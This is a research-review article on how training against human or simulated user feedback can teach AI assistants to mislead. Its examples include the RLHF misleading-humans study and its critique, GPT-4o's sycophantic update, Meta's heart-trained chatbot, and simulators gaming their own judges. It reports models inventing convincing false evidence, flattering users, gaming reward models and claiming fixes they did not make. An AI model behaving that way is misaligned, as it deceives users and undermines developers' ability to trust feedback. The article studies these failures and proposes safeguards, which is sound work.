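The models' accuracy barely improved. Depending on the task, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people. When the trained question-answering model was wrong, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read.

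The programming reward was in effect a very simple simulated user. In a pilot, Wen and colleagues found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. Although no person gave feedback during this training, some of the trained model's faulty programs later passed all of the three to five tests that human evaluators wrote. The model had learned to exploit a simulated evaluator, and this worked on people because the simulation reproduced their habit of writing only a few simple tests.

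The question-answering results are much less secure. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports that the study's code cut each story so short during training that the correct answer was usually impossible to determine. Using GPT-4o as a judge, the paper estimates that about 86–88% of the examples had lost the necessary information. The reward models didn't receive the story at all, so they couldn't check the assistant's answers. Because the assistant couldn't learn to answer correctly either, training mainly rewarded convincing arguments.

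Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two question-answering versions, using complete stories and a newer model, which they prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned more reward while becoming less accurate.

In their summary, they attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text, but their results don't fully support this. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, yet its accuracy still didn't fall as its reward rose. So the older model or the original prompt must have contributed. They also didn't repeat the human study.

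The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault. It truncated roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming. In a reply on the same page, Wen's team argues that shortened inputs are common in training software, and that withholding the story imitates human raters who don't have time to check a long text.

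Despite this criticism, people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models. The study is evidence that a model can learn to persuade people in misleading ways without being told to mislead them, but it is weak evidence that well-run RLHF has this effect. It provides no evidence about targeting, because the models had no information about the individual evaluators.

Williams and colleagues had argued that the study probably understated the danger, because an assistant should find it harder to mislead an unknown rater than a user it knows something about. That argument now has a weaker basis. Micah Carroll, who led the manipulation study with Marcus Williams, also advised the critique. He and his co-authors still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that user feedback has already caused problems in deployed products.

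### The GPT-4o update

The best-known example of these problems is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Later that week, it gave a more cautious explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI thinks these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse. It didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time,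 so we don't know how much the ratings contributed.

Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy.

A more realistic simulated user wouldn't have prevented this mistake, since it would have approved of the update just as the real users did.

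OpenAI's account is evidence of sycophancy in a widely used product, and real user ratings probably contributed to it. Encouraging impulsive actions could also be manipulative, but OpenAI gives no transcripts or figures to help judge this. It also reports little about targeting. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The change was also general enough for OpenAI to recognise the problem within days of the release. If the model had behaved badly with only 2% of users, the company might have taken much longer to notice.

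### What Meta's assistant learned from hearts

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on the effects of training on user feedback. The feedback was the heart that people can add to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Users gave a heart to only about one reply in 1,000.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would receive a heart. The model is a simulated user that gives feedback but doesn't converse, and it learned from real users' reactions instead of a prompt. Across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained directly on hearts, the model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts.

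They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the reward for predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned real users at random to one of the versions, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| Measure | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in real users' heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
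| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The 28% increase is clear in relative terms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 37%, but it amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The 9.7% increase is much less certain. Its interval is about 1% to 19%, calculated as if every message were independent even though one person can send many. According to the paper's introduction, training maintained helpfulness and safety, but the paper's results show losses in both.

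The trained models' replies were more cheerful, with more exclamation marks and about half as many follow-up questions. They also tended to close the conversation. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant exchange, and in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with the heaviest weight on hearts sometimes produced repeated goodbyes, especially when the user's message was unclear.

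The reward model had other flaws that were potentially more serious. It gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give a refusal a heart, and it was poor at telling true replies from false ones. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias against refusals.

The assistant exploited a feedback model, and at least part of what it learned pleased real people, since they gave more hearts. This isn't clear evidence of manipulation, because a warmer tone may be harmless and an unnecessary goodbye is mostly a nuisance. The study didn't measure whether users were better or worse off.

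The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship, where some users may be lonely or dependent. This hints that the assistant may target such users, but the researchers didn't test that by comparing how it treated different people. The increases could also mean that a warm tone matters more in these conversations.

Who gives the feedback also matters. If 1% of users are gameable but rate replies five times as often as everyone else, they supply about 5% of the ratings, so an assistant trained on those ratings would get more practice with them than their number suggests. Meta's hearts came disproportionately from emotional conversations and a few other kinds, so they didn't represent all users equally.

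### Measuring persuasion and accuracy separately

Researchers can measure directly whether an assistant changed people's minds by asking for their views after a conversation. Hearts and thumbs-up ratings don't measure this. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) randomly assigned the models' prompts, then measured participants' political attitudes and the number and accuracy of each model's factual claims. It also compared how different training methods affected persuasion and accuracy.

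A training method that makes a model more persuasive is more worrying if it also makes the model less accurate. But the study measured average effects on political attitudes, not whether the assistant picked out people who are unusually easy to mislead. One condition used personalised messages, but an assistant can personalise its arguments without saving dishonest ones for the people who will accept them.

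### Invented weaknesses and missed ones

A simulated user can have weaknesses that few real people share. In therapy talk, the gameable patient rewards an assistant for recommending methamphetamine because the prompt describes a patient who mainly wants approval. A real person who depends on a chatbot might still be frightened by such advice, show it to a relative or stop using the app. The rating model is given only the conversation, not the consequences of following the advice. Simulated users who give in when a claim is merely repeated may also have a weakness created by the simulation.

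Harmful behaviour that an assistant learns by exploiting a simulated user's invented weakness can still hurt real users. If the assistant tells a real pharmacist how to steal medication, the advice is dangerous even if she gives it a thumbs-down. In that case, the simulated reward would overstate how much real users like the assistant.

Simulators can also miss weaknesses that real people have. A developer writing a prompt for a typical user would be unlikely to think of making the user reward goodbyes. Meta's reward model learned this only from real users' reactions. Wen and colleagues had to watch people check programs before they could imitate how little testing people do. Simulators would also miss people's susceptibility to emotional appeals if their language models underrate such appeals, and the effects of trust built up over months if they have no way to represent it.

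Some harmful tactics that emerge in simulation would therefore get no reward from real users, and training with real users would produce others that never emerged in simulation. If the simulator lacks a weakness that real users have, an assistant that behaves well after simulated training could still learn to exploit that weakness once its developer starts training it on real ratings. Building the simulator from real feedback makes such an omission less likely, but it also means the assistant could learn to exploit the weakness before it meets any users.

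## What makes a simulated user harder to exploit?

Developers can change how a simulator learns, which users it plays, how often they update it, or when it gives feedback. The first three changes are meant to reduce the simulator's error, V_sim(π) − V(π). Delaying feedback is meant to reduce the gap between what people approve of and what benefits them, V(π) − B(π).

### Learning from what users wrote and thought

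A simulator fine-tuned on chat logs learns what people typed but not why. *MIMESIS*, a project based mainly at Meta, tries to supply the reasons. The researchers first trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to predict the user's next message, using 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. The resulting simulator writes a thought before each message, but the assistant receives only the message.

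In the last stage, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the simulator for behaving like a person on 24 tasks. In one task, it plays a customer who shows one of 13 awkward behaviours that a language model had identified in the annotated conversations. The customer may judge answers by a standard they never state, add requirements once the assistant has made progress, or refuse to answer a clarifying question. In a third of the examples, the simulator has no instruction to show any of these behaviours, so it doesn't learn to be difficult all the time.

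The researchers tested two agents, one trained with MIMESIS and the other with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user, on nine simulators that neither had trained with. The tests covered eight kinds of task, including travel planning, customer service and persuasion. The agent trained with MIMESIS had the higher overall score with all nine simulators. It averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the other agent and about 18.5 for the model they both started from.

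Averaging the eight task scores doesn't reproduce the published totals, so the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The agent trained with MIMESIS also did better in the rankings on individual tasks, which don't depend on those totals. Its average rank among five agents was 2.15, compared with 3.42 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5.

All nine test users were language models, so the result shows better transfer between simulators but not whether people would notice a difference. The remedy addresses both a user who is too cooperative and an agent with too little practice, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

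The paper does compare the simulator itself with people. On τ-bench, the assistant's success rates with MIMESIS differed from those with real customers by about 7 percentage points, averaged across levels of task difficulty, compared with about 19 points when GPT-5.5 played the customer. But the paper names GPT-5.5 as the assistant and gives its success rate with people as 63.6%, the figure that Zhou and colleagues reported for GPT-5.2. If the simulated customers talked to a newer assistant than the people did, part of each gap comes from the difference in assistants.

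The simulator can also overdo a trait. One τ-bench customer is private and reluctant to share information unless necessary. The human playing him asked why the assistant needed his name and postcode, then gave them. In the same role, GPT-5.5 gave identifying details straight away, while the larger version of MIMESIS kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer. No assistant that follows the rules can succeed with a customer who keeps refusing, so training on many of them could teach the assistant to give up on anyone who hesitates.

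### When a simulator games its own training

A simulator trained by reinforcement learning can exploit its own reward, just as an assistant can. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write the next line of everyday conversations. In one version, an LLM judge compared the model's line with the one a person had written and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and one for including the same information. In the other, the model's reward increased with the probability it gave the person's actual line.

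| Training | Judge's reward (maximum 2) | Log-probability of people's actual lines | How often annotators preferred the model's line to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with written reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Predicting people's lines | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Predicting people's lines, with written reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

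A log-probability closer to zero means that the model gave a higher probability to what people really said. Training on the judge's reward raised the reward but lowered the log-probability, which fell further when the model was allowed to reason first. The model had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies full of affirmations and side details, which covered any information the judge might look for. An assistant trained with such a simulator would get a user even more talkative and agreeable than an ordinary role-playing one.

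The judge in this experiment was the same small model that Gandhi and colleagues were training, and only two annotators compared the lines, on 100 samples. A stronger judge might be harder to fool. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used one with 397 billion parameters. It sees a user's earlier messages and two possible replies, one by the user and one by the simulator. It then gives a score *s* from 1, meaning the real reply is clearly the human one, to 7, meaning the simulator's reply seems to be. The reward is

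(min(*s*, 5) − 1) / 6

A score of 4 means the judge can't tell the replies apart and earns 0.50. The reward is capped at 0.67 for scores of 5, 6 and 7. Without this cap, the simulator could earn more by seeming more human than the person it imitates, probably by exaggerating whatever the judge takes for a sign of humanity. Wang and colleagues added the cap because they had seen this kind of gaming in preliminary runs. The simulator still has a small incentive to seem more human than the person, since a 5 earns more than a 4.

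In a test, 360 people read a user's history and tried to pick the real reply. They chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time for chat messages and 50% of the time for Reddit comments. A perfect imitation would score 50%, although the paper treats the higher figure as better. The 95% confidence interval for chat is about 52% to 62%, so participants seem to have found the simulator's chat replies more convincing than the real ones, which the cap was meant to prevent.

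Wang and colleagues also found that using their judge worked better than rewarding the simulator for predicting people's actual replies. Gandhi and colleagues had found the reverse. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Wang and colleagues used a much larger judge and left out a part of Gandhi and colleagues' method that fine-tunes the model directly on people's replies.

*MIMESIS* also reports reward gaming. In its customer-support task, the reward for an awkward behaviour is weighted 40% on showing the behaviour, 30% on its timing, 20% on sounding natural, and 10% on consistency with the facts of the case. At first, 41% of the larger model's attempts announced the behaviour instead of performing it, with lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". The researchers halved the reward for these attempts, and the problem largely disappeared within 50 training steps.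 But because consistency counts for only 10%, a simulated customer who contradicts the case file can still earn up to 90% of the reward.

Neither Turing rewards nor the dialogue experiment included training an assistant, so both are evidence about the simulated user's messages and don't show whether an assistant would learn to exploit it. People and judges compared one reply at a time, so they could notice stiff wording but not whether a user gives in too easily over five turns.

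### More varied and less cooperative users

Developers can also keep the underlying model and change the personas it plays. Suh and colleagues got little benefit from writing personas by hand. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates personas, and kept the versions whose simulated customers behaved most like real ones.

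Two scores guided the search. The first came from a classifier that estimated how likely each simulated customer was to be human, using 19 measurements such as message length and how early the customer gave identifying details. The second measured how well a set of personas covered the range of real customers. Personas that fool the classifier but behave unlike any real customer lower this second score, so it also helps prevent gaming of the first.

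The successful personas had concrete instructions, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering only one question at a time. In a separate run, the researchers started the search with only polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient traits, and the search still reached a similar range of human behaviour. So the difficult customers came from the human data rather than from the researchers' expectations.

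In the first of two tests of the method with people, Chopra and colleagues had 16 annotators read 87 customer-service conversations and judge whether the customer was human. The annotators judged 80.4% of the customers with evolved personas to be human, compared with 80.0% of the real customers and 46.5% of the default simulated ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned one agent on successful conversations with default simulated customers and another on a mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the second agent completed 36.4% of its tasks and the first 29.5%. The second took unwanted actions in 10.2% of its chats, compared with 18.6% for the first. The paper's abstract reports a 23% boost in task completion, which is a relative increase; the absolute difference is 6.9 percentage points. If each agent had about half of the chats, the margin of error on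 that difference is roughly 12 points either way, before allowing for people who took part in several chats. A comparison within tasks was more favourable to the second agent, giving it about twice the odds of success.

This is some of the best evidence that more realistic users help an agent with real people, but it has two limits as evidence about exploitation. The agents learned by imitating successful conversations, which involves much less searching for a simulator's weaknesses than reinforcement learning does. A language model also suggested what participants might say and how they might behave, so they may have acted more like simulated customers than they would have on their own.

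Making simulated users more difficult doesn't necessarily improve training. In *Not Every User Says It All*, a program replaced each sentence of the simulated user's reply, with a probability of 20% or 40%, with a marker for inaudible speech before the reply reached the agent. The simulated user wasn't told about the replacements, and the task and the user's goals stayed the same. This isolates the effect of missing information, but it can't represent someone who withholds an address out of distrust and gives it once the agent explains why it is needed.

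Ordinary reinforcement learning with these simulated users gave no improvement beyond the normal variation between runs. On the retail tasks of τ²-bench, agents trained with missing information did worse than one trained with complete information in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 7.2 points on average. Telling the agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after information was lost, but this changed success by less than two points, while asking once at the right moment helped far more.

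Changing how training assigned credit made the practice useful. Before each action, the agent wrote down what the task required, what was still missing and how it was trying to get it. Training then compared the agent's next moves across conversations that had reached the same point, instead of giving every turn in a conversation the same credit. On a set of booking tasks with 40% of sentences missing, this raised the smaller agent's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%. The method addresses narrow practice, but the same language model played the user in training and testing, so the result doesn't show whether the method reduces exploitation or works with real people.

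### Keeping the simulator accurate as the assistant changes

Training can lead the assistant into conversations that even a good simulator was not trained on. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, fine-tuning the simulator before training the assistant improved the assistant's document editing, but the final test used another language model as the user rather than a person.

A single calibration can also go out of date as the assistant changes, so the developer would have to keep collecting new human conversations and updating the simulator during training. Suppose an assistant has begun to apply emotional pressure in 5% of its conversations, up from one in 1,000. A batch of 400 old conversations would probably contain no examples of how people react to the pressure. A batch of 400 new ones would contain about 20, but to get them the developer would have to let the assistant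 pressure about 20 people.

Dann and colleagues propose looking for such weak spots deliberately, through what mathematicians call a minimax game. One player chooses a policy for the assistant that makes the simulator's error as large as possible. The other chooses a simulator that makes this largest error as small as possible:

min over simulators *S* of [max over policies π of Error(*S*, π)]

The table gives invented errors for two simulators and three policies.

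| Simulator | Gives ordinary help | Applies emotional pressure | Repeats its claims | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

A check against old logs would favour A, because nearly all the logged replies are ordinary help, while the minimax rule favours B. The game can run in rounds. Each round searches for the policy that best exposes the current simulator's flaws, then retrains the simulator on that policy and the earlier ones.

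If the error in the assistant's expected reward is at most ε for every policy, training can't go far wrong. Let π̂ be the policy that scores best with the simulator and π* the one that would score best with people. Then

V(π̂) ≥ V_sim(π̂) − ε ≥ V_sim(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest simulated score. With ε = 0.10, the trained assistant scores at most 0.20 lower with people than the best possible assistant.

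The simulator's error is hard to measure because someone has to know how people would respond to the policies the first player finds. For a chat assistant, these may be the most manipulative policies available. A developer could test annoying or confusing policies on volunteers, but not a policy that encourages drug use. The guarantee would therefore not cover the harmful policies, where the simulator's errors matter most.

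Tennenholtz and colleagues address a different cause of inaccuracy. In their two-product example, a simulator that received the outcome in advance predicted a 50% sales rate for a new agent whose true rate was 80%. If the developer instead gives each simulated customer a preference before the conversation, with 80% preferring the first product, an agent that recommends only that product also gets 80% in simulation. Every training update produces an agent that isn't in the logs, so a simulator that can't respond to such changes would reward a better agent and a worse one equally. The fix is a simple design change, but the developer still wouldn't know how customers would respond to a tactic that no earlier agent used, and the example is a calculation, not a test with customers.

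### Rating the assistant after the outcome

A perfectly realistic simulated user can still reward a false answer if it gives its rating before finding out that the answer is false. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) have the simulated user rate the assistant after seeing what happened next. In their shopping experiments, a customer could learn whether the product met their needs before rating the assistant.

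Suppose a customer asks whether a television has a certain feature, and the assistant doesn't know. The honest reply, "I can't confirm that", earns 0.6 both immediately and with hindsight. A confident "yes" earns 0.9 immediately, but with hindsight it earns 0.9 only if the television has the feature and 0.1 if it doesn't.

| How many televisions have the feature | Honest reply | "Yes", rated immediately | "Yes", rated after the purchase |
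|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

In this example, immediate ratings always favour the bluff. Ratings given in hindsight count against it only when the chance of being right falls below 62.5%, so they discourage it when half of the televisions have the feature but not when 70% do. Delayed feedback therefore penalises deception according to how often it turns out badly, and an assistant can still get better ratings by telling a lie that usually does no visible harm.

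Unlike most of the other remedies, *RLHS* included a test with people after training. Participants reached their goals more often and were more satisfied with an assistant trained on simulated hindsight feedback than with one trained on immediate feedback. The result supports delaying ratings when the outcome is concrete and arrives soon, as with a purchase.

The method would also discourage an assistant from inventing flight bookings, but not from talking customers out of travelling, since that deception stays hidden. It depends on simulating the outcome realistically. If users who follow harmful advice always have a good experience, as in Williams and colleagues' action-advice setting, rating the advice afterwards would strengthen the reward for giving it.

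### What realism leaves in place

More faithful simulators remove tactics that work only on the simulator and keep those that also work on people. In a small example from *MIMESIS*, an assistant told an English learner that it had corrected two missing commas, but its corrected sentences contained no new commas. The real learner thanked it and moved on, and so did the learned simulator. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all questioned the explanation when they played the learner. The learned simulator was the most faithful, so it would reward an assistant for a plausible false explanation that the three less realistic users would have penalised.

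The persuasion scores in the same paper suggest a similar conclusion. The agent trained with MIMESIS was more persuasive than the agent trained with GPT-5.5 with eight of the nine test simulators, and the ninth, Claude Opus 5, refused to play its role in the task. Compared with the untrained model, the MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher with four simulators, lower with three and the same with one. The task doesn't separate honest from dishonest persuasion, so these scores aren't evidence of manipulation. They do suggest that someone who wanted a persuasive agent would train it with the more realistic simulator.

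In *MIMESIS*, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts and noted how the agent could have met the user's needs better. Learning from these notes raised the agent's average score across nine simulators from 29.5 to 31.1. A developer who rewarded sales or time spent in the app could use such notes to teach an agent to recognize when a user is lonely, in a hurry or close to giving in. Wang and colleagues warn that a simulator trained to be indistinguishable from a particular person could also be used to impersonate them in a fraud.

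Whether a better simulator protects users or endangers them depends largely on the reward. Carroll and colleagues trained two recommenders inside the same user model, but the recommenders treated users very differently. A developer who wants to penalise manipulation also needs a simulator that can be manipulated realistically. Using a judge to filter out harmful conversations doesn't replace this, because the judge can miss subtler manipulation.

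### Checks a developer could run

A developer can combine these remedies with four checks, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. None of the checks is an established standard, and the numbers below are illustrative.

**Held-out simulators.** The developer tests the original and the trained assistant with several simulators that weren't used in training. At least one should come from a different model family, and another should have been trained on messages from different users. The developer then measures how much of the gain from training remains, using a judge that wasn't used in training either. Someone should read the conversations behind any extreme score, because a simulator that refuses, as Claude Opus 5 did, gives every agent a zero.

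Next, the developer runs a trivial-persuasion test, which adapts Moore and colleagues' naive persuader to ordinary tasks. The developer replaces the assistant with a short script that does no work and repeats "Your problem is solved" on every turn, then with one that repeats that it can't help. If the first script gets a higher reward, the reward favors empty claims, and the developer should repair the simulator or the judge before any more training. After training, the developer can take the assistant's best-rated conversations, remove the evidence from its messages, and collect new ratings. If the ratings barely change, the evidence wasn't the reason they were high.

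The developer should then read equal numbers of conversations with each type of user, such as 50 with people who seem dependent on the assistant and 50 with people who don't. The developer can learn even more by giving the assistant the same request twice, with one detail about the user changed, and having readers compare the replies without knowing which user received which. The detail shouldn't always be an obvious weakness, because Williams and colleagues' assistant could use even a favourite colour as a cue. If simulated users can state their private thoughts, the readers should see them only after judging the replies, so that a user's satisfaction doesn't influence their judgement.

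An assistant that passes the first three checks can then be tested in a small human study, on tasks where a bad answer does no lasting harm. Participants should compare it with the original assistant, and the developer should check both whether they were pleased and whether their problems were solved. A follow-up a few days later would catch some of the answers that seemed good at the time but turned out to be bad. If people truly prefer the trained assistant 58% of the time, about the margin in the Berkeley study, the developer needs roughly 300 comparisons, each from a different person, for an 80% chance of detecting that preference.

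A study of that size can show whether the average user is better off, but it can't rule out targeted manipulation. If 2% of users are gameable, a group of 100 participants has a 13% chance of including none and will most likely include only one, two or three. Recruiting more vulnerable people would expose them to the harm the study is meant to prevent. For this group, the developer has to rely mainly on the paired transcripts and on a simulator that models vulnerable users from evidence rather than guesswork.
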